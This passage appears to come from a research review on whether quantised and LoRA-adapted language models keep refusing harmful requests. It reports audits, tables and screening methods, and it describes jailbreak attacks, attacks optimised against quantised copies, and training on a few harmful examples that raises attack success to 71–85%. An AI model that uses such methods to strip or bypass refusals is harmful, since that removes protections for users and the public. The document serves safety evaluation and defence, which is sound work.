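| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E, stored in 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| W + ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| W − E (opposite sign) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three builds | −1.8 to +2.7 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
| Random noise, three builds | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.3 to +6.5 |

The numbers are changes in the compliance rate, in percentage points. In the second row, adding the error to a 16-bit model reproduces both changes, so they come from the altered weights and not from how the software handles 4-bit files. Larger amounts of the same error produced larger changes, and reversing the error's sign reversed the direction of the estimated change. The six shuffled and random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero.

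Neither model has a strong general tendency to become more or less compliant when something disturbs its weights. The direction depends on the particular error. Some of the random builds also moved Llama by six or seven points, so rounding error needs no special property to change a model's behaviour. Each new build can have a different effect, so testing one build provides little evidence about the next.

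The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. All three of Llama's shuffled builds became less compliant, by 4.8 points on average, which is nearly half of the real drop, so part of that drop may be a general response to errors of those sizes in those places. The change in the sign-reversed builds was not clearly different from zero, though it clearly differed from the change in the real copies. There were also only six random builds per model.

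Small tests can hide this. When Kaya first ran the W + E check for Qwen on 150 requests, the 16-bit version showed a change of only 0.7 points, while the real 4-bit copy showed a change of 4.7 points. On all 562 requests, the two changes differed by no more than 1.4 points.

Kaya also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these activations. The real rounding error moved both models along this direction in the expected way. It did the same in tests where behaviour had not changed, and so did some of the other builds, so the measurement could not show which copies needed attention.

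Other quantisation methods gave different results on the same two tests:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, round-to-nearest | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

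Chance could account for every change of less than four points in this table. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen but not the one in Llama, and MXFP4 did the reverse. Q4_K_M changed neither model. Its extra half bit per weight doesn't explain the Qwen result, because a round-to-nearest copy with smaller groups also used 5.00 bits per weight and still became 4.1 points more compliant. Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) gives the good Q4_K_M result some support. According to Kaya, no Q4_K_M build in that paper changed refusal by more than 3 points, while some other builds changed it by up to 57.

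### Multiple-choice scores and free replies

Many safety benchmarks ask a model to choose between fixed answers. The software compares the probabilities of the options and records the most probable one, so the model never writes a reply. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, used both this format and free replies to test Qwen3-4B at full precision and in three quantised versions. Some of their results were:

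| Test | Full precision | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, multiple choice (accuracy) | 51.5% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| Ethics, multiple choice (accuracy) | 68.2% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 62.9% |
| Unsafe requests, free replies (compliance) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Requests to deceive, free replies (compliance) | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |

INT8 and INT4 store weights as 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers. The INT4 copy scored as well as the original on truthfulness, but it complied with 33 more of the 300 requests to deceive, a rise of 11 percentage points. That would be hard to attribute to chance in a single comparison. It also complied with 13 more of the 300 unsafe requests, but this rise could easily be chance, especially as the other two versions complied less often than the original. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each test once and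 gave no confidence intervals.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to change far more, with compliance on unsafe requests rising from 56.7% at full precision to 77.6% at INT4, but many of the INT4 replies were incoherent. Asked for an insult, the model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating". Agnihotri and colleagues classed a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, and the share of such replies rose from 3% to 42%. The model's multiple-choice scores moved by about five points or less.

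Incoherent replies rose by 39 points and compliance by 21, so the judge may have counted many replies as compliant merely because they did not refuse. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report how many replies were both incoherent and judged compliant, so the effect on safety is unknown. Multiple-choice tests showed little of the collapse, because a model can still rank four answers when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

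They also optimised an attack specifically against the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B, with modest results. The gap in harmful compliance between the copy and the original widened from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often.

### Comparing methods, and the data they use

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) also found no method that was consistently best across models, benchmarks and numbers of bits. This broader comparison tested 66 quantised variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. One benchmark was a new set of 1,067 difficult questions, for which people also rated the models' answers.

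In their results, the safety ranking of quantisation methods differed widely between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At 4 bits, QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was among the safest methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AWQ did well on Mistral but showed weaknesses on Llama. To check the benchmarks, Kharinaev and colleagues also tested an abliterated Llama, a version whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. Their new questions clearly distinguished it from the ordinary model, but a multiple-choice benchmark did not, so that benchmark is unlikely to detect the effects of rounding.

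Besides rounding, some methods train the model on example data during compression. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an attack success rate of 0.3% at full precision. With ten harmless training examples, the 4-bit copies had rates between 16.9% and 42.3%. With ten examples of harmful requests and harmful answers, the rates were between 71.2% and 85.3%. The methods and the number of bits were the same, so the further increase came from the examples, and whoever supplies them can do more harm than the rounding does.

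Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which does no such training, and reported an attack success rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit Llama. They measured that rate with top-p sampling at 0.7, whereas the 0.3% came from a different sampling setting. With top-p at 0.7, the full-precision model reached 25.1%, so quantisation accounts for about 17 points of the gap between 0.3% and 42.4%, and the sampling setting for the other 25.

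Even those 17 points may not all come from rounding. At the same setting, the 8-bit AWQ copy reached 39.1%, almost as much as the 4-bit one. Rounding errors at 8 bits are roughly a sixteenth the size of those at 4 bits, and Kaya's 8-bit copies hardly changed. If rounding alone were responsible, the 8-bit AWQ copy should have stayed much closer to the original. Another difference between the set-ups, such as the software that ran the quantised models, may have contributed.

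### Repairing a quantised model

Q-resafe is also the name of a repair method. It sends a set of prompts to both the original model and the quantised copy, and marks the original's reply as the better one each time. It then trains the copy on these pairs, much as developers train a chat model on accepted and rejected replies during alignment. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the training minimises

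−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π₀ is the probability of a reply under the quantised copy before repair, and π is its probability after repair. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training responds to differences. The quantity falls when repair makes the original model's reply more likely and the unrepaired copy's reply less likely. Training to lower it is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard alignment method.

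Q-resafe changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to save time and preserve the copy's other abilities. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient, to estimate how much worse the model's predictions would be without that weight. It recalculates the scores during training and rounds each update to the copy's low-precision format.

Updating the top 60% of weights in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours of GPU time. Updating all of them cut it to 1.6% in 2.1 hours, and updating only the top 20% cut it to 13.9% in half an hour. In a separate comparison, ordinary DPO and Q-resafe both reached an attack success rate of 2.4%, but DPO took about three times as long. The improvement comes from the preference training, and selecting weights mainly reduces the time it takes.

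For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. At a temperature of 0.95, this lowered the attack success rate from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the full-precision rate of 29.8%. But it may also have given up most of the memory saving. If they kept their usual 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4, the average would be about 11 bits per weight.

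Q-resafe makes a quantised copy behave more like its original, however safe the original was. This helps when the copy has started to comply too often. Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more often than its original, so applying Q-resafe to it would probably raise compliance with jailbreaks. A repaired copy also has new weights that no one has tested.

Other researchers intervene at different stages. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes moving the quantised weights back towards a region associated with safe behaviour. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantised models lose safety more readily than full-precision ones during further training. Its method starts that training from adapters designed to offset the rounding error.

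Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, try to prevent the damage by strengthening the model before anyone quantises it. They add random noise v of size ρ to the weights θ and measure how much the safety loss f, a score that rises as the model becomes less safe, increases on average:

E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

Further training then reduces this gap, concentrating on the layers most sensitive to noise and to quantisation. The approach assumes that a model which withstands random noise will also withstand rounding. Kaya's results give some reason to doubt this, since rounding errors clearly changed the models they tested, while random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average.

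### Why audits disagree

In published audits, some quantised models refused less, some refused more (including some tested by Prasad and Pal) and some behaved much as before. The effect varies with the model and the build, so audits of different builds can produce different results and all be correct. An audit of one method on two or three models covers very little of that variation.

The result can also depend on whether the test supplies the opening of the model's reply. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the 4-bit Llama was 10.3 points less compliant than the original when each wrote its own opening. When Kaya gave both the same short, agreeable opening on the same prompts, the difference shrank to 1.3 points, which chance could explain. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant only with a supplied opening, and mainly with a strongly compliant one. An auditor who used just one of these formats would have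 found a change in only one of the models.

Small samples can mislead, particularly when a researcher follows up the most striking result. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often than the original: 24 prompts switched from refusal to compliance and 4 switched the other way. On 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. The first result alone would have looked like strong evidence of weakened safety. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained significant. Effects that are followed up because they are large tend to shrink when retested, so Kaya kept a separate set of prompts for the final test.

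Finally, a comparison labelled "quantisation" may reflect more than quantisation. The quantised model may have received extra training, the tester may have changed the sampling settings, or a judge may have mistaken broken text for compliance. Each of these can raise the measured attack success rate even if the rounding itself has little effect. This may partly explain why some audits report much larger safety losses than Kaya's paired tests do.

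### Larger models and floating-point formats

Companies that serve large models often use 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. The values these formats can represent are closer together near zero. In a common 4-bit format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the software scales each block of weights to fit this range.

MXFP4 and Nvidia's format, NVFP4, differ in their scales. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains that MXFP4 scales can only be powers of two. If the largest weight in a block is 0.5, a scale of 1/16 would require the value 8, but the format's maximum is 6, so the weight becomes 0.375. With a scale of 1/8, the weight fits at 4, but the top value, 6, goes unused. NVFP4 has finer scales, one for each block of 16 weights, so it can bring the largest weight close to 6.

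Even a label such as "FP8" doesn't fully specify how a model was quantised. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an FP8 copy in which about 94% of the parameters have 8 bits, while the attention layers and the routers, which choose the parts of the network that process each token, stay at 16 bits. Another developer could convert those parts too. Some copies also round the activations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that using 4 bits for activations as well as weights lowered average benchmark scores by 0.7 points.

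Beam, the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, has 501 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as Kaya's models. Its developer made the FP8 and NVFP4 versions from the 16-bit model without further training, and reports that they keep much of its measured ability. The developer's overall refusal rate for Beam averages over types of harm and conversation turns, so a weakness to one kind of attack could go unnoticed.

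Large models lose less ability than small ones. In *K2-Horizon*, NVFP4 lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points for the 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 32-billion one. Q4_K_M lowered them by 2.1 points for the 7-billion model, 6.9 for the 3.7-billion one and 5.3 for the 0.9-billion one. Safety does not always follow the same pattern. The broken replies of Qwen3-1.7B fit it, but Llama-3.2-3B had the largest change on jailbreaks even though it gave its reference text nearly the same probability after quantisation, closer than either Qwen model did. With only half of the rounding error, the change in probability was probably too small for a routine check to detect, but compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

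How firmly a model refuses at full precision may matter more than its size. In the key-value cache experiment, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B refused 98% to 99% of requests at full precision, and with a 4-bit cache they complied with almost none of those. Mixtral-8x7B, the largest of the six models by total parameters, refused only 73% at full precision, and with a 4-bit cache it complied with about a tenth of the requests it had refused. Kaya cites similar research by Razan and Shivam on 4-bit weights, in which the refusals that failed were the ones that had been weakest at full precision.

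Models that refused most harmful requests did not all keep doing so at lower precision. With a 3-bit cache, Gemma-2-9B still refused 98% of requests, but DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 48%. At 2 bits, Gemma's fell to 8%. These requests were plain, whereas a jailbreak pushes a model towards complying, so even a model that refuses almost all plain requests may be much closer to complying under attack.

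Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and *ReSET* (2026), a study of NVFP4, notes that quantisation errors can accumulate over long reasoning. The replies in Kaya's tests stopped at 128 tokens, and the models did not reason before answering, so the results do not show how often a long chain of thought might shift from refusal to compliance.

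## Can cheaper checks replace a safety test of the quantised model?

No other check has yet identified unsafe quantised builds reliably enough to replace a direct safety test. People who make or download a quantised model usually check that it still writes and answers questions well, but a model can pass that check and still refuse much less often than before. In one set of 51 builds, nine kept or improved their quality score while their measured refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Bits per weight, predictions on ordinary text and measurements of the model's internal activity have not proved better guides. A screen based on the wording of refusals looks more promising, but its only published results come from the data used to build it.

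### Quality and refusals in the same builds

Kadadekar tested the shortcut directly in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* by measuring quality and safety on the same builds. The six models, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion parameters. Each has six or seven GGUF builds, the smallest of which uses 2-bit k-quants, for a total of 40. Five AWQ and six GPTQ builds, all 4-bit, bring the total to 51. These include six baselines, which are the 16-bit builds of four models and the 8-bit builds of the two largest.

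Every build received 735 quality prompts, including summaries, questions and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts on harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. The main quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meanings of the words in a reply with those in a reference answer. Kadadekar calls a row of the results "hidden-danger" if BERTScore rose, or fell by no more than 2 points, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The "near-hidden-danger" label allows a quality loss of up to 5 points. Someone who checked only quality would probably approve either kind of build.

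Nine rows were hidden-danger, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, and one was near-hidden-danger. The table shows changes in percentage points. The judge's figures come from *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) by Banterhearts, the research project that produced the data.

| Build | BERTScore | Refusals, by keywords | Refusals, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
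| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 2-bit GGUF (near) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

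The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B had the largest fall in refusal rate, at 68.18 points. Its BERTScore rose by 8.49 points, and its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of a reply's word sequence matches the reference, rose by 27.29 points. Banterhearts suggests that the copy wrote longer, more structured replies that happened to resemble the reference answers. The quality prompts were ordinary tasks with nothing to refuse, so scores on them could not reflect the lost refusals.

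The 68-point figure comes from keyword matching, which misses refusals in unfamiliar wording. The judge, Gemma 3 12B, measured a fall of 44 points for the same build, which is still a collapse. But for the two GGUF builds among the nine, it measured falls of only 3.6 points, too small to meet the definition of a collapse. Keyword matching is especially poor for Mistral, where it found refusals in 24% of the 8-bit baseline's replies and the judge found them in 91%. The judge's figures support five of the nine rows, contradict two and are missing for two.

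Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that no dangerous row changed class. That makes an error specific to Gemma less likely, but it doesn't explain how the two GGUF rows could qualify on Gemma's figures.

Differences in software, as well as rounding, could explain the AWQ and GPTQ results. The baselines and other GGUF builds ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Rounding rarely makes text much better, so a 27-point rise in ROUGE-L suggests that something else changed too, perhaps the chat template or the typical length of a reply. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B, made with other software and tested on other prompts, did not become significantly more compliant with jailbreaks. Banterhearts calls AWQ and GPTQ "categorically more dangerous"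 than the common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the rounding method from that of the software.

The evidence against relying on quality scores still holds despite this problem, because the scores came from the same builds that lost refusals and didn't reveal the loss, whatever its cause. A quality check would, however, have flagged Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose AWQ and GPTQ copies lost about 13 points of BERTScore as well as 25 and 48 points, respectively, of refusals measured by keyword matching. A poor quality score is therefore enough reason to reject a build, but quality scores can't show that a build still refuses harmful requests.

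### Why pooling the models misleads

Quality could still be useful if it usually rose and fell with safety. Kadadekar checked this with correlations, which run from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) to +1 (they always rise and fall together). The study paired each of three quality measures with each of six safety measures (three scored by rules and three by the judge), once as raw scores and once as changes from the baseline. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other.

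The correlation between BERTScore and keyword refusals was +0.94 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the builds that wrote worse also refused less. It was −0.69 in Phi-2, where the GPTQ copy wrote better and refused far less. Pooling the models gave +0.12, which is close to zero and hides the strong relationship in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kadadekar describes this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

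The pooled figure also depends heavily on which builds it includes. According to Banterhearts, leaving out the 2-bit builds changes it from +0.12 to −0.20, and leaving out Llama-3.2-1B raises it to +0.49. An auditor could get a reassuring or a worrying answer from the same study, depending on the builds chosen.

The count of 36 out of 36 is less conclusive than it sounds. If quality and refusals were unrelated, each model's correlation would be positive or negative by chance. All six would have the same sign in only one of 32 pairings on average, so nearly every pairing would have mixed signs anyway. The correlations within each model also rest on only five to eight builds. The result is good evidence against a quality rule that works for every model, but weak evidence that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some of them.

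In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, coherence and refusal rates appeared to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.92). This correlation came largely from the 3-bit and 2-bit copies, where refusals counted by keyword rose by 19 and 16 points, but the judge found no change in either copy.

### Bits per weight and likelihood

Auditors can read a build's bits per weight from the file without running the model. Banterhearts counts 4.85 bits for Q4_K_M and about 4 for the AWQ and GPTQ copies. On Llama-3.2-1B, refusals as scored by the judge fell by 0.5 points for Q4_K_M, 37 for AWQ and 44 for GPTQ. Software differences may explain part of that gap, but Kaya also found that bits per weight did not predict which builds changed, because the effect depended on the particular rounding errors.

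Likelihood on reference text is a more direct measure of damage. The tester gives the model an ordinary text, such as an encyclopaedia article, and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p_i )

where p_i is the probability of the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A higher figure after quantisation means that the model predicts the text less well.

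Experiments on quantising the key-value cache show why no single perplexity cut-off would work for every model. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when quantising the cache raised its perplexity by only 3%. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, a 3-bit cache raised Gemma-2-9B's perplexity by 52%, from 7.73 to 11.72, but the model still refused 98% of harmful requests. A limit strict enough to catch Mistral would also reject Gemma. The Mistral figure may overstate the net loss, because the model may also have begun refusing some prompts it used to answer, as Mixtral did.

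Perplexity is an average over every token, so common words dominate it and losing a rare ability can leave it almost unchanged. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that perplexity usually ranked quantisation methods correctly but understated the damage. Each model lost facts that only it knew six to eight times as often as facts that all the models knew. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), two models had almost the same rise in perplexity at 2 bits, but one lost 43.6% of its definitions of rare words, about twelve times as many as the other. Neither study measured refusals, but they are probably vulnerable in the same way, since encyclopaedia text contains few harmful requests and few refusals.

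Perplexity identifies broken builds. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 with a 6-bit cache, which is enough to reject that configuration without a safety test.

### Measurements inside the model

Measuring the model's internal state could in principle detect lost refusals without generating or judging any replies. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) describes several attempts to do this on the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

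One check used the "refusal direction" in a model's activations, which had not helped Kaya tell which copies had changed. The researchers found this direction by averaging the activations for 100 harmful prompts and subtracting the average for 100 harmless ones. They then calculated the cosine between the original model's direction and the quantised copy's, which is 1 if the directions are identical. The cosine was at least 0.98 for every copy. It was 0.995 for the GPTQ copy of Phi-2, whose refusal rate, measured by keywords, fell by 55 points. It was lower, at 0.982, for the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate fell by only 21 points.

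A high cosine shows that the quantised copy still separates harmful from harmless prompts along much the same direction, but not whether the later layers turn that difference into a refusal.

First-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its reply:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy in the opening tokens, where refusal is concentrated, might rise when refusal weakens, but it mostly reflected the quantisation method. AWQ raised entropy in four of five models, and GPTQ lowered it in five of six. In Llama-3.2-1B, entropy rose from 2.47 to 2.54 with AWQ and fell to 2.08 with GPTQ, although the refusal rate, measured by keywords, fell by more than 60 percentage points with both.

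Entropy also doesn't show which token is likely. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a refusal and 10% to a compliant opening, which is an entropy of 0.33 nats. If quantisation swapped the two probabilities, the model would usually comply, but its entropy would be unchanged, so a check for uncertainty would not detect the problem.

Banterhearts also examined the 5% of neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. On average, quantisation disturbed these neurons about 1.4 times as much as the others, which may help explain why it can weaken refusals. But the ratio was above 1 in every build, and it averaged less in the hidden-danger builds (1.34) than in the rest (1.50).

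The statistical tests behind these negative results are weak. The published averages are consistent with a comparison of seven hidden-danger builds with four others, all copies of Qwen models. Two of those four were Qwen2.5-1.5B copies whose refusal rates had fallen by 25 and 48 points, and they weren't labelled hidden-danger only because their quality fell too. Even a perfect detector of lost refusals would therefore have struggled to separate the two groups. The individual builds are better evidence because they show large losses of refusals with almost no change in the refusal direction, while entropy rose in some and fell in others.

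Internal measurements that work on the original model may stop working after quantisation. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that researchers can try to interpret. Rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits slightly improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the active features. An auditor who monitors a model through such features would have to recheck them on the quantised copy.

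### A screen based on the wording of refusals

The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) looks for changes in how a model refuses. Many chat models open most of their refusals with the same few words, and Kadadekar found that builds which refused less often also tended to vary these openings more and to write longer refusals. The index combines four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of openings that are distinct, how evenly the refusals are spread across the openings, and the average length of a refusal. Its formula is

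RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here φ is the size of the change in a feature from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. The weight w is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk.

In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, the share of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The copy's RTSI score was 0.43. RTSI flagged 22 of the 45 non-baseline builds as moderate or high risk, including all nine hidden-danger builds and the one near-hidden-danger build.

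Catching all ten dangerous builds is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kadadekar set the weights, scales and cut-offs using the same 45 builds. The lowest-scoring dangerous build, the 2-bit Mistral-7B, scored 0.107, so a slightly higher cut-off would have missed it. The ten were not a fresh random sample, and eight of them come from three models. Even with a fresh random sample of ten, all caught, the 95% interval for the share of dangerous builds caught would start at 72%.

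Kadadekar also ran a leave-one-out check, recalculating the weights and scales from 44 builds and scoring the remaining one. RTSI still flagged all ten dangerous builds. But the calibration data always included other builds of the same model, and the features and cut-offs stayed fixed. *Technical Report 163*, a follow-up from the same project, calls the original result partly tautological and proposes testing RTSI on model families that were not used to design it.

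Researchers also need to settle what counts as dangerous before anyone can validate the screen. The follow-up's table lists refusal gains of 15 and 9 points for the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B, but the original paper lists losses of 23 and 21 points for the same copies. The follow-up's smaller sample of harmful requests may explain the difference.

Another build of the same model, in Q4_K_M, lost exactly 10.00 points on refusals, as measured by keywords, and 0.9 points on quality. It meets the paper's definition of hidden-danger but isn't on the list, and its RTSI rating was low-risk. That rating may well be correct, since the judge's scores showed no change in refusals, but RTSI's perfect score depends on leaving this build out.

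### Choosing what to test first

A screen can still help an auditor who has many builds and limited time. In *Technical Report 163*, the nine builds with the highest RTSI scores accounted for 76% of the refusals lost across all 45 builds. When the researchers paired a build whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 5 points with one whose rate had not, the build with the larger fall had the higher RTSI score 84% of the time. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B were false alarms, since both scored about 0.44 although their refusal rates had fallen by only 4 and 2 points.

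Simpler rules did almost as well on the same data. The share of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten dangerous builds, and the change in refusal rate on the screening prompts caught eight. Flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, 2-bit and 3-bit build would have caught all ten without running any builds, while selecting 23, one more than RTSI. That rule was also chosen after the results were known, and it could fail on other models or software.

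Calculating RTSI requires the model's replies to about 100 harmful requests, so an auditor who does it has already run a small safety test and might as well have the replies judged. Kadadekar's safety test took about 35 GPU-hours for all 51 builds and the main judge took another 15, or roughly one GPU-hour per build in total. The quality test took about 40 GPU-hours. For small models and a fixed list of prompts, skipping the safety test therefore saves very little GPU time. Attacks that optimise a separate prompt for each request take much longer, so an auditor using them has more reason to start with the builds that a screen has flagged.

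## What does an adapter change that a test of the base model misses?

An adapter changes the weights a model computes with, so the adapted model may refuse more or less often than the base model did when tested. Recent studies disagree about the average effect of well-meant training, but most found wide variation between adapted models. The result also depends on how strongly the adapter is applied, which other adapters are loaded, and whether the operator quantised the base model before or after adding the adapter.

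### How an adapter works

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. To make a LoRA adapter, the training software compares the model's predictions with the desired reply to each example. It then adjusts the small matrices B and A, but not the base matrix W, to make that reply more likely. If the examples are maths problems, training rewards correct solutions but doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, because the examples contain no such requests.

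The adapted model computes with

W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank (the number of columns in B) and α is a number that the developer chooses. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected about 50,000 adapter configuration files from Hugging Face. Some 48,000 were for LoRA, and the most common settings were r = 4 and α = 16, which multiply BA by 4. An operator can change this factor after training. At half strength, an adapter that would have added 0.10 to a weight adds 0.05, so two people with the same adapter file can be running different builds.

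Operators can merge an adapter into the base model by adding it to W once and saving the sum as a new full-size model. Otherwise, they keep the adapter separate, and the software computes Wx and BAx for each input x and adds the results. One copy of the base can then serve many adapters. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Punica, a serving system that processes requests for different adapters together on a shared base.

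Sharing one base model among many adapters saves a lot of memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at full precision, and an adapter with 0.5% as many parameters takes up 0.08 gigabytes. The base and twenty such adapters take up 17.6 gigabytes, whereas twenty merged models would take up 320. One server may therefore use the same base with different adapters for two users, and a safety result for the base describes neither user's build.

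### Evidence that ordinary training weakens refusal

In 2023 experiments on models that are now old, Qi and colleagues found that training on as few as ten harmful examples could raise the attack success rate above 90%, according to the summary in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026). They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, and both models gave more harmful replies afterwards.

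*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested the same two collections on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The researchers trained on 14,624 examples from each collection, excluding safety-related ones, and sent the adapted models 440 unsafe requests without any jailbreak. Compliance rose substantially for both models with both collections. The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced 73% compliance with one seed and 82% with another, although random sampling of the replies accounts for part of that gap.

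*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training LoRA adapters on a task as narrow as grade-school maths substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for this fragility. Alignment may mainly affect the first few tokens of a reply, or it may depend on a small share of the weights. Training for a new task may also push the model out of a "safe basin", a region of possible weight settings in which it behaves safely. These explanations are compatible, and none predicts how much a particular adapter will change refusals.

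Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published, including some not made with LoRA. They scored each model on five sets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar prompts, and separately on how often it accepted harmless requests. The table shows changes from the original chat model in percentage points, where a negative number is a worse result.

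| Published model | Safety | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *From Llama-3.2-1B* | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (function calling) | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC (function calling) | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *From Qwen3-1.7B* | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |
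| hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (function calling) | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, which includes the abliterated model and an early version of Llama not yet trained to follow instructions. Without those two, the average loss is 3.3 points, and most of it comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. The Qwen group gained 0.7 points on average.

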